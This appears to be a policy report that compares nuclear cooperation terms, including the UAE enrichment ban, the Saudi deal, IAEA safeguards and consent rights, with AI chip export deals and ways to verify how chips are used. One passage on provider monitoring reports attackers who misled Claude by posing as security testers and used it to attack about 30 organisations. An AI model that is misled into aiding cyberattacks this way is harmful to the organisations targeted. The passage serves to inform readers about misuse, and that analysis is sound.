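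A ban on the technology gives early warning. A government that already enriches uranium for fuel can turn to weapons without building anything new, and outsiders have to guess at its intentions. If a government has promised to have no enrichment plant, it breaks the promise when it starts building one, and nobody has to prove what the plant is for. Detection can still fail, because centrifuges fit into small or underground sites, as Iran and North Korea have shown.

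### The Emirati ban of 2009

The UAE had decided against enrichment and reprocessing before it signed an agreement with the United States. In a 2008 white paper, its government proposed buying fuel abroad under long-term contracts instead. It signed a first agreement with the Bush administration on 15 January 2009. The two governments then renegotiated the text, mainly to turn the Emirati policy into a binding ban, and signed the new version on 21 May. In his message to Congress, printed with the text in the U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), President Obama described the ban as the first that a US partner had accepted in an agreement of this type.

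Article 7 bars the Emirates from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities" on its territory and from any activity there relating to enrichment or reprocessing. The definition of a sensitive facility also covers plants that produce heavy water or make fuel containing plutonium. The ban applies wherever the equipment comes from, so a Russian centrifuge plant would break it, as would one of Emirati design. But it applies only within the country, so the Emirates can pay a foreign company to enrich its fuel, as many countries with reactors do.

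The agreement runs for 30 years, but Article 7 continues to apply after that for as long as supplied equipment or material remains in the country in usable form. The Emirates also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license exports, a condition no earlier American agreement had included. The protocol entered into force in December 2010.

By promising the United States not to enrich, the Emirates agreed not to use part of its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT. It did not give up the right itself, which Article 12 preserves for both parties. The Emirates also obtained some protection against being the only state in the region to accept this limit. In a clause modelled on Egypt's 1981 agreement, the United States confirmed that its terms for the Emirates would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it might give any other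 non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East.

As Nephew (2026) notes in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, the Emirates can renegotiate if another country in the region gets a better deal. The United States must then give the Emirates the details on request, as far as its laws allow, and consult about possibly amending the agreement, but the ban stays in force until both governments agree to change it. The clause would still put the United States in an awkward position, because it would have to explain why a partner that gave up enrichment should have worse terms than one that refused.

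Obama hoped the agreement would serve as a model for the region, but few states followed it. Taiwan accepted a comparable ban when it renewed its agreement in 2014. Vietnam, which concluded an agreement the same year, would only state in the preamble that it intended to rely on the international fuel market. The Obama administration had already decided in December 2013 to consider each country separately instead of requiring a ban from all of them.

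Nephew, who was deputy special envoy for Iran under President Biden, gives two explanations for this resistance. Rival suppliers did not ask for the same sacrifice, and Saudi Arabia, a long-standing American partner, considered the restriction discriminatory because other countries had avoided it. He adds that Russia and China have since won reactor contracts while American vendors have won very few. He thinks American nonproliferation conditions may have contributed, but that generous Russian and Chinese financing is probably part of the reason.

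### The Saudi path to enrichment

Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated for more than a decade, and the talks were stalled for most of that time over US demands on enrichment and the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on 22 July, presents the resulting agreement as the legal foundation for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades.

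The Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, describes a staged procedure that could lead to enrichment. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. They are to examine whether enrichment makes commercial sense, whether the IAEA could safeguard it, what proliferation risks it carries, and which technologies the United States might develop at home and later deploy in Saudi Arabia. After the study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consent in writing. They would also consult about transferring American enrichment technology.

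A plant built with that technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, the upper end of what most power reactors need. The two governments would have to complete another study before the plant could enrich further, up to 20 percent. Some research reactors use such fuel, but enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. If the agreement enters into force in December 2026, the date projected in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the first study would end around December 2028.

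The agreement does not authorise enrichment now, but it creates a procedure for authorising it and leaves the United States free to refuse at the end. Public descriptions of these clauses go too far in opposite directions. Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment, according to WPXI, while the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* takes the text as confirmation that the United States will support a Saudi decision to enrich.

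Some of the most important terms may be in two confidential side letters. According to press reports, if the study favours enrichment, the United States would build a "black box" plant in Saudi Arabia, designed to keep Saudi personnel away from the centrifuge technology. If the study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would wait ten years and could then develop it alone or with another supplier.

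The Saudi limits of 5 and 20 percent apply to a plant that uses American technology, whereas the Emirati ban covers every plant on Emirati territory. The published Saudi agreement therefore contains detailed promises about American goods but no general promise to forgo enrichment. The reported ten-year wait would be such a promise, but it would be temporary, and its text is not public.

Nephew, writing before the text was public, defended parts of this approach. He considered an economic study sensible because a Saudi decision to enrich after an unfavourable finding would be an obvious warning sign. He also saw merit in black-boxing if stronger inspections came with it. The Arms Control Association is more sceptical, warning that knowledge could leak during the study or through the information that Saudi regulators and the IAEA would need, and that a Saudi government could seize the plant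 if relations broke down. It also notes that the United States has never given enrichment technology, black-boxed or not, to a state without nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the agreement argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer conditions, but the Arms Control Association doubts this. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 2011, the Group's non-binding guidelines have allowed enrichment exports only to states with the Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement. Neither country has sold Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, which gives it a commercial reason to discourage customers from making their own fuel. These points weaken the supporters' argument, though a country outside the Group could still sell the technology.

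Gulf News' *2 US senators move to block Saudi nuclear deal* reports that Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, who introduced a resolution to block the agreement, warned that better terms for Saudi Arabia could lead other countries to reconsider their commitments. The Emirates is the clearest candidate because it can invoke the equal-terms clause. It would still have a flat ban on enrichment while its neighbour had a route to approval, which is arguably a less favourable term already, although American officials could reply that a study is not yet permission to enrich.

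### What G42 gave up

Recipients of AI have also given things up, mostly Chinese suppliers. The fullest known example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42.

G42 had worked with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and American officials worried that advanced technology could pass through it to China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. The following month, the chairman of the House select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied the allegations about its Chinese ties. By February 2024 G42's investment arm had sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

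On 16 April 2024, Microsoft announced the investment, which gave it a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for AI developers. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and that the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had been closely involved in the negotiations.

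Microsoft and G42 called the security agreement that accompanied the investment an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although no government is a party to it. It contains assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. The companies wrote it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments but did not publish its text. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. He also said that a later phase might involve exporting advanced chips and model weights, which led senior House Republicans to ask the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China.

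The deal did exchange access for restraint. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. The A100, released in 2020, is a unit of measurement here, since much of the actual hardware is newer. Microsoft described these as chips for its own data centres, so they remained under its control. But that month the Commerce Department also licensed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips directly, subject to security and reporting requirements.

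G42 mainly accepted limits on its suppliers. It gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments, but nothing the companies announced prevents it from training models of any size. The nearest nuclear counterpart is a clause in the Saudi agreement under which the kingdom will work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. That list favours American companies, although the two governments can add others. Keeping out Chinese equipment may well protect American technology from theft. It also leaves the customer with no alternative to American suppliers, which those companies would want even if the technology were harmless.

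### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set general terms for the AI trade with its January 2025 diffusion framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Commentators described the result as three tiers.

The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal. Most other countries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Poland, could each import computing power up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and companies that met strict security standards could apply for separate, much larger allowances.

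A government could double its national quota, to about 100,000 chips, by signing an arrangement with the United States that brought its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy into line with American aims. This was the closest any general AI policy has come to Section 123, because a state would have received more technology in return for its own promises. But the basic quota required no agreement, whereas a country without a Section 123 agreement cannot buy an American reactor. Governments that signed would have promised to protect the technology, but they could still have developed their own frontier models.

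The rule would also have required developers to get a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its closest allies. Openly published weights were exempt because anyone could already download them.

The quotas would have limited the models most countries could train, but probably would still have allowed very large ones. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A country that put its whole quota of 50,000 chips into one cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The quotas would have become more restrictive over time, as American companies built much larger clusters and frontier models used more computation.

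Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, because repeal requires a notice in the Federal Register. The department promised a replacement and meanwhile continued to negotiate with individual countries.

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft of a possible replacement rule, under which larger chip exports would face more scrutiny. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require the recipient country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department said it wanted to formalise the approach of its Middle Eastern agreements, under which the Emirates had already promised matching investment in the United States. The department withdrew the draft about a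 week later without publishing it.

The investment condition would have had a different purpose from the gold standard. A country that pays for a data centre in Texas gives the United States money, and perhaps an asset to seize if the country behaves badly, but it does not give up any dangerous activity. Section 123 does not require such investment, and in the Emirati nuclear agreement the United States even promises not to seek commercial advantage by withholding its consent.

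### Looking for an AI equivalent of enrichment

A gold standard for AI would need an activity that a recipient could give up. Uranium enrichment suits this because it brings a state close to a bomb, it requires a plant that negotiators can define and inspectors can recognise, and a country can have nuclear electricity without enriching uranium itself. Training frontier models, holding model weights and making chips each share some of these features.

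**Training frontier models** is the closest match in function. It turns widely available ingredients into the most capable systems, some of which could help with cyberattacks or weapons research, and few organisations can afford it. A country can also benefit from AI without training frontier models itself, by using hosted models as the Emirates uses imported nuclear fuel.

The forbidden activity is hard to define. The chips that run a model for a hospital can also train a new one, so a data centre's purpose is harder to identify than an enrichment plant's. Negotiators could limit the computing used in training, as the Diffusion Rule did for model weights, but the limit would soon be out of date. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.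 At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in four years with about one sixty-fourth as many. The enrichment needed for a bomb does not fall in this way, so a 5 percent limit will mean much the same in 2050 as it does now.

A developer can also get around a limit on training by improving a published model or by distilling a hosted one, which means training its own model on the hosted model's outputs. Either method may take far less computing power than training from scratch. A workable ban would have to cover both methods without preventing hospitals and universities from adapting models for their own use.

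**Holding model weights** is more like stockpiling enriched uranium than enriching it, because the weights already contain the capability. A state could promise not to hold frontier model weights and lose little in daily use, because hosted access gives it the same answers. However, inspectors would struggle to verify the promise, because the files fit on a few drives. The promise would also have little value if the state could train a comparable model itself, or if a developer elsewhere published one.

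Recipients with hosted access, such as Malta, do not receive the model weights, but only because the supplier withholds them. As far as is publicly known, Malta has not promised to forgo obtaining weights elsewhere.

**Making chips** would be the easiest activity to monitor, because a factory for advanced chips costs many billions of dollars and depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. A promise not to build one would be clear, and inspectors could check it. But chipmaking is closer to making centrifuges than to enriching uranium with them, and a state that can buy centrifuges does not need to make them. The Emirates could renounce chip factories and still train large models on imported chips. For South Korea and Taiwan, the same promise would mean closing some of their most important industries.

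A limit on frontier training is therefore the closest equivalent to a ban on enrichment, but suppliers would have to revise it often and combine it with controls on model weights and large clusters. The Gulf deals are also unusual in nuclear terms. A cluster of advanced chips can do the equivalent of both enriching uranium and generating electricity, so a supplier that sells one outright has in effect handed over an enrichment plant along with the reactor. A data centre that an American company operates on Emirati soil is more like the black-box plant reported for Saudi Arabia. The host country has the building and gets the output, while the supplier tries to keep control of the technology inside.

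A recipient would also have stronger reasons to refuse a ban on frontier training than a ban on enrichment. Imported reactor fuel produces the same electricity as domestic fuel, but a foreign model may handle the national language badly, reflect another country's choices about which requests to refuse, and become unavailable when that country's government objects. The United Arab Emirates accepted the enrichment ban after it had renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. No comparable treaty on AI exists, and the United States would be asking others to give up an activity that its own companies are expanding as fast as they can.

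No publicly known AI deal requires a state to forgo frontier development, though confidential contracts and licences could restrict what a buyer does with particular chips. The usual ban on distillation restricts only how the customer uses the supplied service, much as Section 123's ordinary conditions apply to supplied goods. It does not stop the customer from training a model on other data.

The reported division of the Emirati chips limits how much computing local companies control. But if the Emirates receives the reported maximum of 500,000 chips a year and American companies operate about 80 percent of the capacity, as Adamson estimated, local companies would still get about 100,000 chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed that many only over about three years, even with a government agreement, and the new chips are more powerful.

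Several recipients are developing their own models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its Falcon models since 2023, and G42 helped release the reasoning model K2 Think in September 2025. Humain develops Arabic models in Saudi Arabia. In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build domestic foundation models with public support. SK Telecom led one of the teams, and its parent, the SK group, became an OpenAI partner two months later.

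## Safeguards and inspection

A promise not to enrich uranium, or not to pass chips to China, is worth more if someone can detect when the recipient breaks it. In nuclear trade, safeguards serve this purpose. Nuclear security uses guards, fences and locks to keep out thieves and saboteurs, while safeguards check on the recipient's own government, which employs those guards and may itself want to divert the material.

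### How nuclear safeguards work

The state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant so that inspectors can work out how material might leave it. Article 7 of Saudi Arabia's safeguards agreement, published by the IAEA, divides the work in the usual way. The kingdom must run its own system to account for its nuclear material, and the agency verifies the results, partly by taking independent measurements.

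Material accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. At the end of each period, the operator compares the stock that the books predict with the stock actually present. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Nuclear material is fairly easy to count at a power reactor, because the fuel arrives in assemblies with serial numbers. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gas have to measure their material, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten times the IAEA's figure.

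Inspectors therefore use physical checks as well as accounting. They seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and install cameras to record movements in places such as spent-fuel ponds. During inspections they count items, compare the books with the plant's records and take samples. They also wipe surfaces to collect dust, because enriching uranium beyond the declared level usually leaves particles that a laboratory can identify.

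### What inspectors may see

The oldest kind of safeguards covers only particular items, such as a supplied reactor and its fuel. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this kind. Inspectors can establish that the supplied reactor is not contributing to a weapons programme, but the state may have another reactor that they never inspect.

Comprehensive safeguards, which both the NPT and Section 123 require of states without recognised nuclear weapons, cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Their weakness is that inspectors routinely visit only the places the state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed regular inspections of its declared material while pursuing a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the inspected site.

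Iraq's programme and North Korea's concealed activities led the IAEA to adopt the model Additional Protocol in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, the protocol lets inspectors visit uranium mines and places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and research laboratories. The state must also report more of its research and imports. Most importantly, the agency can ask for access to undeclared sites to resolve an inconsistency or check that nothing is hidden there. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, but 144 states and Euratom have ratified one.

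### The Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2009, but until 2024 a special arrangement for states with very little nuclear material exempted it from most inspections. It has refused the Additional Protocol. The United States accepted this refusal and negotiated a substitute, which the two countries' energy ministers signed in July 2026 together with the Section 123 agreement.

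The substitute is a bilateral agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* cites a November 2025 report to Congress in which the administration promised not to transfer nuclear material or equipment until the agreement is in force. The two governments asked the IAEA in October 2026 to prepare the necessary measures. The agency's board approved the text on 18 November, according to diplomats cited in *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

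The agreement applies to "covered sites". Saudi Arabia must use these sites for any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing it undertakes under the Section 123 agreement, and for the related research. It has 180 days to give the IAEA a list of the sites, with the use and contents of each building, and must update its declarations every year. It must also report nuclear imports from the United States and provide a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities.

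Under the Saudi terms, inspectors may visit any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and may take environmental samples. The notice periods match those in the model Additional Protocol. The Saudi terms are therefore close to the protocol's at covered sites, and differ mainly in where else inspectors can go.

### The dispute over undeclared sites

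In *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, objects that inspectors would have no right under the Saudi agreement to visit undeclared sites, where covert work might be going on. By FDD's count, only two countries with a Section 123 agreement lack an Additional Protocol, presumably Argentina and Brazil, which had already set up a joint system to account for each other's nuclear material.

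The Arms Control Association reads the text the same way, though more cautiously. If a visit to a covered site does not settle an IAEA question, the two governments must immediately consult the agency on how to resolve it, but the text does not appear to oblige Saudi Arabia to open another site. Uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does alone would probably also fall outside the agreement.

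The administration's assessment for Congress records that Saudi Arabia declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. If Saudi Arabia had an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA could ask to see such a site at a day's notice. The bilateral agreement would give the IAEA no such right unless the site became a covered one.

Administration officials reply that the supplementary safeguards more than compensate for the missing Additional Protocol, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An unnamed official quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) added that the agreement contains every nonproliferation term the Atomic Energy Act requires. This is narrowly correct, because the Act does not mention the Additional Protocol. According to AGSI, a 2020 defence law does restrict submitting agreements with countries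 that lack one, but the President can proceed if he justifies the omission to Congress.

The critics are worried about a secret plant supplied with secret material, but the reply mostly concerns diversion, which means the removal of material from places that inspectors already know. The assessment sent to Congress says the bilateral agreement gives added confidence against diversion. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, said of the IAEA that "we would know if there were anything different going on", which is more than the bilateral agreement can guarantee.

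War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia's existing comprehensive safeguards agreement already allows the IAEA to request a special inspection of a suspicious site and report violations to the UN Security Council. According to the article, the IAEA found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 under the same type of agreement, without relying on an Additional Protocol.

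Special inspections have a poor record, however. When the IAEA requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Iran was also applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily between late 2003 and early 2006, which gave inspectors wider access than its basic agreement did. War on the Rocks concedes that limiting inspectors to covered sites may make it harder for the IAEA to conclude that Saudi Arabia has no undeclared activities. Because the IAEA depends on its members' cooperation, it will hesitate longer to request a special inspection, which amounts to an accusation, than a visit under the protocol, which can be fairly routine.

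Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the Saudi terms "very satisfactory" for this agreement, but acknowledged that the protocol provides more access. Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement* quotes him as telling the board that the agency would have access to "any sites" for enrichment and reprocessing in the kingdom. The Arms Control Association describes a narrower text, which covers such work only when it falls under the American agreement. If Saudi Arabia later built a plant alone or with another supplier, comprehensive safeguards would still apply once the plant held nuclear material, but the additional terms would not.

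### Who checks chips and data centres

AI access deals divide the work of checking among several parties, most of them on the supplier's side. The company that runs a data centre finds out who is renting the chips and who owns that customer, and compares the names with American lists of prohibited parties. The AI trade calls this "know your customer", a term borrowed from banking. In the May 2025 framework, the Emirates promised to help with these checks, but the published summary does not explain how.

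The operator also handles security. Physical measures include guards, entry logs and an inventory of the machines, while cyber measures limit who can administer the machines or copy data from them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of protection. They judged that no developer could yet reach the highest level, which would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The security terms for the Gulf data centres are in confidential licences and contracts, so outsiders cannot tell which level they require.

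Most of these measures correspond to nuclear security rather than nuclear safeguards. They protect American technology in Abu Dhabi from Chinese buyers and thieves. An inspector in the nuclear sense would also check how the Emirates itself uses the chips, and no published AI deal gives anyone that task.

American officials have some powers of inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, sends staff abroad to check whether goods are where the exporter claimed. It has only about a dozen officers overseas for this work, which also covers aircraft parts, machine tools and many other goods. In 2024 the Bureau created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. An approved operator must report to the Bureau and accept on-site reviews. This is the closest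 of the published AI controls to an inspection right, although it depends on the operator's consent and covers only the approved site.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published unusually detailed conditions for chip sales to China, which has no AI access deal with the United States. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the exporter must supply several certifications.

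Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory must test it in the United States. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing, and must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau can disqualify it at any time and for any reason.

The exporter must also obtain a description of how the buyer checks customers who use the chips over a network, and must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military users and other prohibited parties may not have access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer or its customers will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. The exporter must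 describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

The laboratory can verify its part of this well because it has the chips. Once they are in China, the Bureau depends largely on the buyer's statements to the exporter. The rule lets the Bureau confirm certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not require the buyer to admit inspectors, and American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation for a visit. In nuclear terms, the rule combines a thorough inspection before export with a declaration that inspectors may never check.

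Some of the other conditions do not concern misuse. For example, exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers or delay American orders.

### Chip location checks

Smuggling is a practical problem for any chip control. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Location checks are meant to reveal such smuggling without a site visit.

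In the most discussed design for checking a chip's location, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. The signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

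The method works like a seal that inspectors can read from a distance. It cannot show where a chip has gone if the chip is switched off or disconnected, though the exporter would have reason to ask about the chip if it stopped responding for a long time. The method relies on the key staying secret. It also does not reveal who is using the chip or for what, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip over a network.

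Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. As introduced, the Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips, and exporters would have to report any sign of diversion or tampering. Congress had not enacted it when the Bureau issued its China rule in January 2026, and that rule does not require location checks.

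Nvidia opposes compulsory controls built into its chips, but in December 2025 it confirmed that it was developing optional software that would let data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. The software would help honest owners track their chips, but smugglers would not install it. Recipients also have grounds to be suspicious of such features. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown functions, and the company denied that they did.

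### Monitoring by the provider

When an AI supplier hosts the model, it can see directly how customers use it, which no nuclear supplier can do. Automated filters can flag a dangerous request within seconds, and staff can look for patterns across many accounts. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have to reconstruct months of activity from records, seals and samples.

Anthropic has published two cases that show the strength and limits of monitoring. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company noticed the activity in September, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts. The attackers had misled the model by posing as employees of a security firm who were testing defences. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent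 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Monitoring exposed the campaign only after the companies had obtained the models' answers.

These are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders have no routine way to check them. The provider chooses what to look for and what to publish, and may be reluctant to accuse a large customer. Some customers also negotiate for the provider not to store their requests, which protects confidential work but leaves fewer records to investigate afterwards.

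This kind of monitoring ends when the supplier hands over chips or weights, but an American cloud company that still owns the machines can at least see who rents them and how much computing each customer uses.

### Whether a neutral inspector exists

The IAEA belongs to neither the supplier nor the recipient. It employs inspectors of many nationalities, and its board of 35 states can report a violation to the Security Council. It is still open to political pressure. The Times of Israel notes that its director general, Rafael Grossi, was running for UN secretary-general when he praised the Saudi terms, and needed the United States at least not to oppose him. But he answered to a board that included other governments, which could read the text before approving it.

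AI has no such independent body. The Bureau is part of the supplier's government, the laboratory must be American, and the cloud operator and model provider earn money from the customers they monitor. Several countries have institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities, but these institutes do not inspect how foreign buyers use the models.

This affects how much others trust a finding. If the Commerce Department announced that G42 had let a Chinese company use its chips, the Emirates could dismiss the charge as commercial rivalry. If the department found nothing wrong, critics in Congress could suspect it of wanting to protect sales. Nuclear trade also began in a similar way. The agreements of the 1950s relied on American inspectors, and the IAEA took over much of their work only in the 1960s. AI suppliers could hand their checks to an international body later, but the China rule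 and the published parts of the Gulf deals do not provide for one.

### What could play the part of nuclear material

Nuclear accounting works because matter does not multiply or vanish. If 10 kilograms of plutonium enter a store and 9 are there at the next count, someone must explain the missing kilogram. A count would not reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave every authorised copy in place.

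Chips are much easier to account for than model weights, because nobody can copy them and a missing one leaves a gap in the rack. Inspectors could count them much as they count fuel assemblies. But the danger of a chip depends on what it computes, and a full count would show only that the chips were still in the building. A chip that has never moved may have spent six months training a model for a prohibited user, whereas plutonium is not in use while it stays in a sealed container.

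Computing time would be a closer equivalent to nuclear material. At the rate assumed for the Diffusion Rule's quotas, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a month. The owner could declare how it had used that capacity, and inspectors could check for a gap between the declared work and the total, as nuclear inspectors check for material unaccounted for. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole cluster for about ten months, so it would be hard to hide within the measurement error.

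Inspectors would still need to know whether the declared work was the work actually done. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are processing. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched the training runs the owner had declared. The scheme would need trusted hardware or software on the chips, an inventory of large clusters and owners willing to admit inspectors. Cloud companies already do part of the necessary accounting when they record computing time to bill customers. However, no publicly known AI access deal requires anyone to declare that computing time to an outside inspector.

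## Consent rights over retransfer and further processing

A consent right is the supplier's right to approve or refuse what the recipient later does with supplied goods, or with what it makes from them. A recipient of American nuclear material needs US permission to move or reprocess it. Inspectors can find out that a recipient has done either, but they cannot permit or forbid it. A consent right restrains a recipient less than the Emirati ban on enrichment, because the supplier can give approval, even years before the recipient acts.

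### How far the right reaches

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement for Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018) requires Britain and the United States to get each other's written consent before letting supplied material or equipment leave their territory or control. The same rule covers reprocessing, enrichment and any other change "in form or content", except irradiation, since running a reactor alters its fuel. Each country also gives the other a list of the places where it stores separated plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium, and may not keep material covered by the agreement anywhere else.

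The consent right also covers nuclear material used in supplied equipment or produced with it. If a utility buys an American reactor and runs it on Kazakh uranium enriched in Russia, the plutonium in the spent fuel is still subject to American consent.

Consent rights can apply to both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* quotes a State Department fact sheet on the South Korean agreement that refers to "express reciprocal consent rights". The United States therefore also needs permission for some of what it does with nuclear material from its partners.

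### Subsequent arrangements

The United States usually gives consent through a "subsequent arrangement" under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, a term that also covers supply contracts, physical security and the storage of spent fuel. The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* requires the Secretary of Energy to obtain the agreement of the Secretary of State and to consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy then publishes a notice, with a written finding that the arrangement will not harm American defence and security. The arrangement cannot take effect until 15 days after publication.

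Many of these decisions involve small amounts of material. In January 2006, the Department of Energy's *Office of Arms Control and Nonproliferation; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2006) gave notice of a retransfer of five irradiated fuel rods containing 7,448 grams of American uranium, under the agreements with Euratom and Norway.

Reprocessing has a stricter procedure. The Secretary of Energy must send reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and wait for 15 days of continuous session. If the plant had not handled power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act took effect, the Secretaries of Energy and State must also judge that reprocessing there will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to "timely warning", or whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the recipient could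 turn the material into a bomb. For older plants, the Secretary of Energy need only try to secure comparable conditions.

This test is hard for a reprocessing plant to meet, because separating plutonium removes one of the slowest steps toward a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components, but only one to three weeks if it started with pure plutonium oxide. Inspectors who visit monthly might discover the loss of the oxide too late.

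The law also gives the recipient some protection. The United States must consider requests in a timely way, and must try to answer faster where an agreement already sets the conditions. Congress added that it did not intend the section to ban the reprocessing of foreign-owned fuel permanently or unconditionally.

### Consent case by case and in advance

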